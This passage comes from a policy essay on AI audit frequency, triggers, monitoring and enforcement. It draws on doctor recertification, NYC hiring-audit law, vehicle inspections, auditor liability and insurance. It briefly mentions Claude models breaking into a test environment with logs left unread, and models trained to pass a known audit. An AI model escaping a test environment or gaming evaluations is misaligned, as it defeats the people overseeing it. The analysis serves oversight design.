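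Costs did change, with annual spending per patient growing by $167 less among the doctors who had to recertify, a saving of about 2.5 per cent. Gray suggested that studying for the exam had taught them to order fewer unnecessary tests and referrals. Each of these doctors had 88 of the patients on average, so the saving would come to about $14,700 a year per doctor. That is far more than the fee for staying certified, which *The $12 Billion Board Certification Process* (Singh, McCrae and colleagues, 2025) put at $263 a year across all the American specialty boards. Even with no effect on admissions, the requirement may have been worthwhile. But Gray and several co-authors worked for ABIM, according to MDedge's *Studies*, so it would be good for an independent team to repeat the result.

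An independent study by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification* (2014), compared the quality of care given by 71 internists with time-limited certificates and 34 with lifelong ones at four hospitals for military veterans. Across 68,213 patients, it found no significant difference on any of ten measures, such as screening for bowel cancer and control of blood pressure. The researchers disclosed no conflicts of interest. With so few doctors, though, the study could have missed a real effect. For example, the odds that a patient took aspirin after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 0.58 to 1.68 times as high in one group as in the other. The doctors with lifelong certificates had also qualified earlier, and a statistical adjustment can't fully separate the effect of a doctor's generation from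 the effect of a rule that depended on it.

A later study by Gray's team, funded by ABIM, looks much more favourable to recertification. *Associations Between American Board of Internal Medicine Maintenance of Certification Status* (2018) covers 1,260 internists who all qualified in 1991. Twenty years later, 786 were still certified and 474 were not. Doctors who had stayed certified gave regular blood-sugar tests to 58.4 per cent of their eligible diabetic patients, compared with 54.4 per cent for the others. For mammograms, the figures were 72.0 and 67.8 per cent. However, all 1,260 had faced the same requirement, so the study compares doctors who chose to meet it with doctors who didn't. As in the earlier example, careful doctors may have been more likely to stay certified, which could explain the whole gap.

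The newest evidence has a similar limit. ABIM (2025) reported on more than 4,000 hospital doctors who took its new knowledge test. The corresponding author was Gray, now ABIM's principal health services researcher. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8 per cent less likely to die within a week of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 admissions. The deaths all occurred in the two years before the doctors began the test, so taking it can't have caused the difference. The study is good evidence that the test measures something that matters to patients, but it provides no evidence that the test improves care.

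Doctors seldom recertified when it was optional. *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013) looked up leaders of the profession's main bodies and editors of a leading journal who held lifelong certificates in general medicine, and found that only 9 per cent had recertified. Even on ABIM's original task force on recertification, only three of 17 members had done so. Those who didn't may have thought the programme useful for other people, or may just have been busy, but they evidently didn't think it was worth much of their own time.

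### Doctors in Britain, teachers in Texas

Britain introduced a system for renewing doctors' licences without an exam in December 2012, after several scandals, including one over a family doctor who was a serial killer. Under "revalidation", doctors have a yearly appraisal and collect evidence such as patient feedback. Usually every five years, a senior doctor recommends whether to renew the licence.

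*Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019) followed 19,334 senior hospital doctors in England. After revalidation began, doctors still awaiting a recommendation stopped working for the public health service at 2.33 times the earlier rate, and those with a positive recommendation at 1.85 times. Death rates did not differ between patients of doctors who left and patients of doctors who stayed, so revalidation did not seem to push out the weaker doctors. Revalidation applied to every doctor, leaving no comparison group, so other changes at the time could explain some of the departures. Doctors who already planned to retire also had little reason to finish the process. Still, the study is a warning that repeated checks could drive people out of a field with only a few hundred experts.

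Appraisals also took time. In a survey that Gutacker and colleagues cite, doctors reported spending 26.4 hours on their latest one, which amounts to about 15 years of full-time work each year for every 1,000 doctors.

The benefits are harder to find. MDDUS's *Revalidation “starting to have an impact” says GMC* (2016) reported that four in ten doctors in a survey had changed how they worked after their last appraisal, but only 16 per cent of those invited replied. The final evaluation, commissioned by the medical regulator, the GMC, found that most of the changes concerned further training. The GMC's *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* found no statistical evidence that detecting problems earlier had reduced the number of doctors whom employers reported to the regulator. Appraisers did find and resolve some concerns, especially about health and the workplace. Many doctors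 doubted that appraisals would catch a bad doctor, and a dishonest one could presumably leave the worst cases out of the file. A yearly AI audit that relies on documents the developer selects would have the same weakness.

In 1986, Texas instead required working teachers and administrators to pass a reading and writing exam to keep their certificates. Shepard and Kreitzer reported in *The Texas Teacher Test* (1987) that more than 200,000 people took it. About 97 per cent passed at the first attempt, and about 99 per cent had passed after a second. The test could remove the few who struggled to read or write, but it could hardly distinguish good teachers from mediocre ones, because it didn't examine their teaching.

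Pass rates are similarly high among American internists. ABIM reports that 98 to 99 per cent of the certificates due each year meet its assessment requirement. We can't tell from the pass rate alone whether nearly all the doctors are competent, the prospect of a test makes them study, or the test is too easy.

### Tests, course credits and measured results

Many professions let people renew their credentials by attending courses. The National Board of Physicians and Surgeons (NBPAS), a rival to the established medical boards, requires 50 hours of relevant courses in the previous 24 months but no exam. NBPAS (2026) says that most applications take less than six minutes.

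The established boards belong to the American Board of Medical Specialties (ABMS), which argues that courses aren't enough because people are bad at judging what they don't know. A doctor may choose courses on familiar subjects and never discover the gaps in their knowledge. Its evidence review (ABMS, 2024) cites studies in which doctors with higher exam scores prescribed more safely and their patients were less likely to die from missed diagnoses. These studies suggest that exams identify weak doctors better than attendance records could, since everyone who attends a course gets the same credit.

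Courses still help a little. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 81 trials and found that such courses typically raised the share of care that followed recommended practice by about 6 percentage points. Unlike most of the evidence on exams, this comes from trials designed to measure cause. Nobody seems to have compared the two directly by randomly assigning doctors to renew by exam or by course.

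Measuring the work itself may be more effective. From July 2002 the body that accredits American hospitals applied standard performance measures. According to a study that Buscemi and colleagues cite, the share of heart-attack patients who received aspirin on admission rose from 78 to 93 per cent over two years, and the improvement came from hospitals that had started lowest. The study had no comparison group of unmeasured hospitals, so some of the rise might have happened anyway. But passing an exam on aspirin doesn't ensure that a doctor remembers to prescribe it, whereas a hospital could improve its aspirin figure only by giving aspirin more often or falsifying records.

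Airline pilots have regular checks that come closer to real work. American airline captains must fly a check at least once a year, usually in a simulator, with another check or a training session in between. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard checks. Nearly all the pilots responded well when an emergency came in the usual way, but their responses were worse and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. They had learned what to expect in the check as well as how to handle the emergency. An AI auditor who runs the same test every year would face a worse version of this problem, because a developer can train a model on the test.

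Medical boards have recently moved away from the big exam. Buscemi and colleagues note that about three-quarters of internists used to begin renewal in the ninth year of the ten-year cycle, rather than learning continuously. Since 2022 ABIM has let doctors answer up to 30 questions a quarter instead, with immediate feedback and a pass or fail after five years. In 2026, 85 per cent of those due for assessment chose this option, according to ABIM's *News and Notes* (2026). This format lets a board add a question as soon as a new danger appears, as the obstetricians' board did during the Zika outbreak. An AI auditor could do the same after the discovery of a new kind of attack. ABMS acknowledges, however, that nearly all the evidence on outcomes predates the new system.

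### Who earns from renewal

Doctors have complained about the boards' fees for years. VUMC News' *Study questions fees of medical specialty boards* (2017) reports that two surgeons, Drolet and Tandon, found that the 24 boards had a combined surplus of $24 million in 2013. Exam fees made up 88 per cent of revenue, while exams accounted for 21 per cent of spending, according to Sleep Review. ABMS replied that revenue was about $313 per certified doctor, which it considered reasonable.

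The surplus later grew. Singh and colleagues put it at $47 million in 2022 and the boards' combined net balance at $839 million. They estimated that doctors now in practice will pay about $9 billion over their careers to stay certified. The internists' board, ABIM, had revenue of $105.8 million and expenses of $69.4 million in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *Revenue and Expenses*. Renewal brought in 59 per cent of that revenue, or about $62 million. The board and its foundation together had more than $186.6 million in net assets by June 2025 (ABIM, 2026).

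A board that gets most of its income from renewal is not a neutral judge of how often doctors should renew. But a surplus doesn't show that renewal is useless, and a non-profit body needs reserves.

NBPAS isn't neutral either, since it sells the alternative and gains potential customers when hospitals stop requiring certification from the established boards. In September 2023 it complained to the Federal Trade Commission that ABMS was using monopoly power to exclude competitors, according to its *Federal Trade Commission Seeks Public Comment*. NBPAS also publicises a 2018 letter in which the US Justice Department warned that Maintenance of Certification might harm competition and raise the cost of care.

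In August 2026 Florida's medical board allowed doctors certified by NBPAS to advertise themselves as specialists. In its *Statement on the Florida Board of Medicine’s Decision* (2026), ABMS objects that Florida had to exempt NBPAS from its rule that a certifying body must run its own initial exam. If renewal exams improve care, competition between certifiers will reward the one that requires least, much as opinion shopping by AI developers would reward the most lenient auditor. If the exams don't improve care, a less demanding certificate saves doctors time and harms nobody. The evidence from internists is consistent with both views.

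Courts haven't settled the dispute. In October 2025 an appeals court rejected a claim that the psychiatrists' board had illegally tied renewal to first certification, although it thought the complaint showed a monopoly (MLex's *American Board of Psychiatry and Neurology wins against US tying case* (2025)). A separate monopoly claim against the internists' board can proceed, according to ACOI's *ABIM Lawsuit* (2026), written by one of the plaintiffs. That claim is over a policy that affects osteopathic doctors, not over renewal.

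AI auditors will have the same interest in frequent renewal. If six developers each pay $5 million for an audit, auditors earn $30 million a year from annual audits and $60 million from half-yearly ones. The second audit may be worth the money, but a body that sells audits shouldn't decide how often they are required.

### What more frequent car inspections achieved

Cars allow a cleaner test of inspection frequency than doctors do, because a government can inspect some cars more often than others and compare their accident rates. Fosser's *An experimental evaluation of the effects of periodic motor vehicle inspection on accident rates* (1992) describes an experiment in Norway that randomly assigned 204,000 cars to three groups. Inspectors checked 46,000 cars every year for three years, another 46,000 once in that time, and the remaining 112,000 not at all. The inspected cars were in somewhat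 better condition, but accident rates did not differ between the groups.

The evidence from New Zealand is slightly more encouraging. Cars there used to switch from yearly to six-monthly inspections once they reached a certain age. Keall and Newstead (2013) estimated that the switch reduced safety faults by about 13.5 per cent and injury crashes by 8 per cent, though the reduction in crashes could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 15 per cent. They still thought the extra inspections, which cost about NZ$500 million a year, were very probably not worth the money.

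In both countries, the inspections found real faults but prevented few crashes, probably because most crashes have other causes, such as speed or a driver's mistake. Repeating an AI audit more often will likewise reduce harm only if the audit examines something that causes it. Checking a committee's minutes every month, for example, would mostly create more work for the committee.

### How fast an AI audit goes out of date

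Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or how people use it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. In 2026 METR separately assessed Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, so an annual audit of one version would have provided little evidence about the others.

Suppose a developer releases a new model every two months and an auditor thoroughly tests the one on sale in January. If the report takes three months, customers will be using a different model when it comes out. Five more models will be released before the next audit. If each has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious weakness, the chance that at least one will is about 23 per cent.

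A doctor's medical knowledge fades over years, so it changes little between an exam in January and the following March. But an AI developer can replace its model overnight, and the new model may have abilities the old one lacked. The number of changes since the last audit is therefore a better measure of how outdated the audit is than the number of months.

AI models are also easier to retest than doctors in some ways. An auditor can keep an exact copy of an old model and run the same test on the old and new versions to see what has changed. Many tests can run automatically, thousands of times. Frequent recertification burdens doctors mainly by taking time they could spend with patients, but the parts of an AI audit that a computer can repeat need much less professional time.

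The company that builds the model is more like a doctor. Its security habits, its staff's willingness to report problems and its managers' respect for their own rules usually change slowly, and an auditor needs interviews and records to judge them. Reviewing these yearly seems reasonable, unless there is a major change, such as most of the safety team leaving.

### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

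A fixed date prevents the developer from postponing the audit by arguing that nothing important has changed. But the developer also knows when the auditor is coming, and may tidy up beforehand and relax afterwards. The internists who started renewal in the ninth year behaved similarly. Gujarat's back-checks avoided this problem because they were unannounced, and an AI auditor could likewise request test records from a randomly chosen month.

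Fixed dates also leave a predictable delay. If weaknesses appear at random times, the next audit comes an average of six months later with yearly audits and six weeks later with quarterly ones. Audits can also miss weaknesses, which lengthens the delay. If each audit has an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a weakness, the average delay is 18 months with yearly audits and four and a half months with quarterly ones. This calculation overstates the benefit of frequent audits if the auditor keeps using the same method, because a test that can't detect a weakness in January will probably miss it again in April.

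A release can trigger an audit instead, so that the model is checked when the risk changes and before customers get it. The law would have to define how much change requires an audit. If it covered only "major" releases, a developer could avoid audits by splitting a large change into several minor releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 addressed this by calling for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of smaller improvements had accumulated. A law could set similar limits, although a measure based on computing power may miss a change to the safeguards or a new tool that lets the model act on the internet.

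A full audit before every release would also be slow. Even the most basic audit, AAL-1, can take a few months, so a developer with a new model every two months might spend most of the year waiting. It would be more practical for auditors to repeat the tests for the most serious dangers before each release, examine whatever the developer changed, and save the interviews and review of company records for the yearly audit.

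Incidents should trigger an audit too. After the break-ins by Claude models, for example, an auditor who had approved the test environment would have had good reason to withdraw the approval at once. The trigger shouldn't depend on the developer's judgement of how serious an incident was, because the developer could avoid an audit by calling it minor. Even then, an incident that nobody has noticed won't trigger an audit.

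Continuous monitoring could shorten that delay. Software can check every hour whether the safeguards are on, whether the company has changed the model's settings, and whether the model has begun to answer requests it used to refuse. But somebody has to read the results, and Anthropic's records of the April break-in went unread. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, there would be 1,000 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 21 people working full time.

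A monitor can also detect only what its designers thought to look for. Auditors who work inside a company all year may grow friendly with the people they watch, which makes rotating auditors more important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend combining the three approaches: deep periodic reviews for what changes slowly, extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents, and automated monitoring for what changes fast. They also suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that the finding lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An auditor might write, for example, that a conclusion about bioweapons applies only to a named version of the model, with a named filter in place and no access to laboratory software. If the developer removes the filter, it can no longer quote the conclusion, even if the annual audit is only a week old. Illinois doesn't require such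 conditions. Adding them would cost little and would prevent some of the false confidence an old report can create.

### Renewing the auditor's approval

Auditors' knowledge also goes out of date. A team that could find every planted weakness in 2026 might miss most of those planted in 2028, so working auditors should retake the practical test, perhaps every year. The evidence from medicine gives little reason to rely on hours of courses instead, though they would be easier to count.

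An approval that expires also gives the regulator a regular chance to remove a poor auditor, because the auditor has to apply for renewal and officials don't have to build a case for taking the approval away. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality*, reports that in November the US government refused to recertify two organisations that settle disputes over medical bills. Insurers cheered the decision, and both organisations said they could appeal. The insurers' reaction points to a risk that arbiters facing renewal will try to please whoever has influence over the decision. An AI regulator could reduce this risk by publishing the test for renewal in advance and applying it to every auditor.

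### Learning the right interval

The studies of internists were possible because ABIM exempted doctors who had qualified before a certain date from recertification, so researchers could compare them with doctors who had to recertify. A law that put every AI developer on the same audit schedule at once would leave no exempt group to compare, and there are too few frontier developers to get a reliable comparison by auditing some yearly and others every six months.

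Regulators could compare updates instead of companies by having auditors fully review a random sample of the minor updates that wouldn't normally trigger an audit. If the auditors found serious weaknesses in several of them, the threshold for an audit would be too high. Clean results would be less conclusive at first. After 20 reviews without a serious weakness, as many as one minor update in seven could still contain one that the auditors were able to find. About 60 clean reviews would lower that limit to one in 20. Auditors could complete that many in a year by reviewing ten updates at each of six developers.

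## What follows a bad finding

A weakness stays dangerous until somebody repairs it, however often auditors visit. A regulator can order the repair, directors can demand it, customers can leave, an insurer can refuse cover, or injured people can sue. Illinois relies mainly on its Attorney General, but a bad finding isn't itself a violation there. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023 but specifies even less about what must happen after an audit, and researchers have studied the results closely.

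### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the law made New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

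The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of Black applicants and 50 per cent of white applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. American agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination above 0.8 or none below it. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

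Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city planned to rely on publicity to make employers want fairer tools, since applicants could avoid employers with biased ones.

### Why most employers published nothing

Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 to see whether applicants could find the audits. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the results and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

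The study can't show whether the roughly 95 per cent of employers that posted no audit were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers could buy the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each said it made decisions. An employer that posts no audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool doesn't count, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from a violator. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

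Some employers probably had a bad result to hide. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

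Hiding a bad audit can make financial sense. One violation, fined at the maximum rate every day for a year, would cost $547,500. A 1 per cent chance of that fine has an expected cost of about $5,500. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant to sue. If publication raises the chance of a $2 million settlement by five percentage points, its expected cost is $100,000. These figures are invented, but hiding the report would still cost the employer less on average if the fine were ten times as likely.

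The law did change the behaviour of at least one employer, which told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City to comply, but still used them elsewhere. This helped applicants only if the employer's human recruiters, whom nobody has to audit, were fairer than the tools.

### What the published audits left out

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of the audits that employers and software vendors did publish. It collected 116 audits from the law's first 16 months and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. In the student survey, by contrast, nearly all of the 386 published ratios were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios for different combinations of race and sex. If every audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4 per cent chance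 of being below 0.8, we would expect more than half of them to contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

Even the good ratios were often unreliable, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing applicants could change a group's selection rate:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

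For example, if a tool selects 45 of 100 women and half the men, the ratio for women is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 50 applicants who didn't state their sex, and all of them were women, the selection rate for women falls from 45 to 30 per cent and the ratio to 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that could be checked might have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure was 28 per cent.

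Some auditors had no real applicants to study. The city lets them use "test data" when an employer has too few records. One audit used scores from a random number generator, so it could not show how the tool treats people.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a problem at any one of them. Suppose a tool selects 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white applicants for one job, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.5. For a second job, it selects 180 of 300 applicants from each group. The combined ratio is 0.91, although the ratio for the first job is still 0.5.

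In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined about 4 million applications screened by the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Across all positions, the tools recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about 82 of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, the ratio was below 0.8 and chance was unlikely to explain it. An employer could therefore publish the combined figure in good faith without knowing that its own position was one of the 82.

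### A regulator that rarely looked

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Complaints are a poor way to find violations, because an applicant who receives no notice has no reason to suspect that software rejected them. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had no new money to acquire it. She described its policy as an "education-first approach".

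In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. When they called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

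The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the quality of the audit. One company could have several, and the Comptroller called them only potential, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. But the result looks worse because the department examined only employers that had at least tried to comply. It took them from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by university researchers and civil-liberties campaigners.

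Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the department also had an arrangement with the city's technology office for advice on whether a tool fell under the law, but seldom used it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to consult the technology office, check that employers renew their audits each year and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, report that the department declined to investigate all the potential violations or to find out why so few people complained. The department said that it had limited resources and, although it had hardly looked, that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations.

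The department became much more aggressive in 2026 under a new mayor and commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new data-analysis division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. But the department's first priorities were hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. In February the department inspected employment agencies and sent notices to more than 270 of them, but it was targeting agencies that prey on job seekers, not missing bias audits (DCWP, 2026). In October The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the commissioner's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. By mid-November the department had apparently still not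 announced a fine under Local Law 144.

An AI regulator in Illinois would avoid some of these problems. A revenue threshold is easier to check than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and there are so few frontier developers that a missing report would be obvious. But the Attorney General could still read an audit without noticing what was wrong with it, as the department did with its 32 companies.

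### When inspections change behaviour

Better evidence on enforcement comes from California, where the safety agency inspects some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent more. The study found no sign that inspections led to job losses or drove companies out of business.

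This is a far better result than Levine and Toffel found for the ISO 9001 quality standard. The inspectors looked for physical hazards such as unguarded machines, and could fine an employer and order it to fix them. They could act before anyone was hurt, and the employer hadn't hired them.

More inspections don't always help, however. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan returned to Gujarat's pollution board to study its own inspectors instead of private auditors. The board doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen set of factories, with the extra visits assigned at random among them. These factories complied only slightly more often.

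The board normally chose which factories to inspect, and concentrated on those it suspected of polluting most. Half of all factories could expect less than one visit a year, while the dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters, and the board kept its costly penalties mainly for those. Inspectors therefore recorded more ordinary violations, with little consequence for the factories. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a visit chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the board had poor information about which factories were dirtiest, so it could have done better with more accurate monitoring.

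The visits were random in both studies, so randomness alone can't explain the different results. A more likely explanation is that California's inspectors could get ordinary hazards repaired, while Gujarat's regulator mostly acted on extreme ones. If so, an AI regulator should decide how it will respond to moderate failings before it pays for more audits.

Choosing which companies to inspect matters less in AI than in Gujarat, because a regulator could visit all six signatories of the White House accord. It would still have to choose what to examine at each company. Most inspections could cover whatever the last auditor criticised, and the rest could cover randomly chosen models in case the auditor missed something. If the auditor reports ten failings and officials have time to check three, they should probably check the three that could cause the most harm, even if others are easier to prove.

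### Boards and customers

A company's directors can act faster than a regulator, and they don't need to prove a violation first. But whether they act may depend on whether anyone tells them about the problem. In 2015, three people died after eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by the American company Blue Bell. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria over several years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a shareholder sue the directors for failing to set up any system to monitor food safety.

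American directors usually lose such cases only if they acted in bad faith, so the threat is weak when they have tried to supervise the company. But it gives them a strong reason not to ignore a written warning. A law could use this by requiring the auditor to present serious findings to the board in person, without managers in the room, and requiring the board to record its decision on each one. The committees promised in the White House accord would be natural recipients. This would cost almost nothing, though it would work less well at a company whose founder controls the board.

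Customers have a simpler remedy, which is to buy elsewhere, but the best-known evidence that this works is disputed. In 1998 Los Angeles began to make restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows. Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that hospital admissions for food poisoning then fell by 20 per cent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case with better data and found that the effect disappeared. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades were introduced, and admissions fell by the same amount in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading.

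Restaurant grades were an unusually favourable case because diners could read a single letter at the door and walk to another restaurant. In New York, the students looking for hiring audits often gave up after clicking through nearly 20 pages, and the reports they did find were mostly tables of figures with little explanation. An applicant who needs a job may not be able to avoid an employer anyway. Customers of an AI developer have more choice, but the worst failures would mostly harm other people, as with a false pass on bioweapons safeguards. Large business customers could help by signing contracts that require a developer to fix serious faults found in an audit by a set date. They would have most reason to do so for faults that threaten their own data.

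### Suing the auditor

If an auditor carelessly passes a dangerous model, victims who lose only money may struggle to sue the auditor, because American courts have been reluctant to allow such claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender relied on an accounting firm's favourable report about a rubber importer that was actually insolvent. New York's highest court held that the lender couldn't sue the accountants for carelessness because it had no contract with them. Judge Cardozo feared that one slip could otherwise make accountants liable to an unlimited number of strangers. The lender could still sue for fraud, which might include giving an opinion that the accountants didn't genuinely believe. Many states have since let people sue for carelessness if the auditor knew that they, or a small group they belonged to, would rely on the report.

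Courts have been more willing to help people who suffer physical injury. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a widely used statement of American law, someone paid to provide a service that protects others can be liable for doing it carelessly. The victim must also show that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty the client owed to the victim, or that somebody relied on the work. In 1967 a federal court in Delaware used this rule to let an injured man pursue a claim against Underwriters Laboratories, which had approved the design of a fire extinguisher that exploded.

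Someone injured in a cyberattack by an AI model might be able to bring a similar claim. The victim would have to prove that a careful auditor would have found the weakness and that the developer would then have fixed it. The second would be hard to prove in Illinois, where the developer doesn't have to follow the auditor's advice. The auditor could also argue that it had agreed only to check the developer's conduct against the developer's own framework and had never promised that the model was safe.

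The German certifier TÜV Rheinland used much the same defence after a scandal over breast implants. It had certified the quality system of the French company PIP, which secretly filled its implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the EU's top court ruled that a certifier had no general duty to examine the implants or make surprise visits, although it had to act if it saw evidence that they might be faulty. The court left each country to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected one patient's claim that year, but a Paris appeal court held in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. A legislature that wants injured people to be able to sue an AI auditor should therefore state what the auditor must examine, because otherwise auditors can best protect themselves by keeping their audits narrow.

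Liability can also make auditors refuse to give an opinion, as many did on duties under the Digital Services Act that the Commission was investigating. The clearest example comes from credit ratings. American law used to protect rating agencies from certain claims by investors when a bond's sales document quoted their ratings. The Dodd–Frank Act removed this protection in July 2010, and the agencies avoided the new liability by refusing to let issuers quote them. The securities regulator required a rating in the sales documents of some bonds backed by loans, so issuers could no longer sell those bonds. Within days the regulator told Ford's lending company that it wouldn't enforce the requirement, and it later extended that assurance indefinitely.

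Credit rating agencies that kept rating bonds seem to have become more cautious without becoming more accurate. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015), Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Act, agencies gave corporate bonds lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and investors reacted less to downgrades. An AI auditor who feared lawsuits might similarly protect itself by describing every model as potentially dangerous, which would give the public no useful information.

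A cap on damages could reduce these problems. Suppose the law limits an auditor's liability for carelessness to ten times its fee, or $50 million for a $5 million audit, and requires the auditor to carry insurance for that amount. In the earlier example, honestly reporting a bad finding costs the auditor $4 million on average. With this cap, a false pass would cost more than that if the chance of exposure were above 8 per cent. The cap would be too low for most catastrophic risks, so liability can't replace inspection. The law could leave damages unlimited for an auditor who knowingly gave a false pass, and require every auditor to reach a conclusion or explain in detail what evidence was missing.

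### How insurers inspect

An insurer that inspects a customer has its own money at stake, because it pays the claim if it misses a defect that causes an accident. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, still sends engineers to examine the boilers it insures. If an engineer finds a crack, the company can demand a repair and cancel the policy if the owner refuses. It doesn't need to prove in court that the owner broke a law, and it can act on a suspicion too weak for a fine.

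Insurers have less reason to share what they find. A regulator can learn from a published audit that several developers share a weakness, but an insurer that discovers this may keep it private for commercial advantage. An insurer can also respond to a danger by charging more instead of insisting on a repair. If a fault adds $2 million to expected claims and would cost the developer $3 million to fix, the insurer and developer may both prefer to raise the premium by $2 million, even if the fault also threatens people whose losses the policy doesn't cover.

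Scholars disagree about how much insurers reduce risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often have better information than governments and use prices, inspections and safety advice to make their customers more careful. Abraham and Schwarcz reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers do this less often than people suppose, partly because an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may then lose them to a cheaper rival. Boilers suit insurers because engineers know what makes them explode and have many past explosions to learn from. Insurers of frontier AI have neither advantage, so they would probably depend on the same few evaluators as everyone else.

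Insurers can be sued over bad inspections too. In *Nelson v. Union Wire Rope* (1964), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an insurer that had carelessly inspected a building site in Florida where a hoist later fell with workers on it. Insurers warned that they would stop inspecting if they had to pay for every missed hazard, and many states passed laws to protect them. Those laws kept inspectors on the sites but left injured workers with one fewer party to sue. For AI, a legislature could limit this protection to inspectors who report serious dangers to the regulator, so that the public gets something in return.

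A developer can avoid an insurer's demands by going without insurance. Making insurance compulsory would prevent this, but if insurers then refused to cover a developer, they would in effect ban it from operating. Lawmakers would need to decide beforehand whether they want insurers to have that power.

### Legal protection for a passed audit

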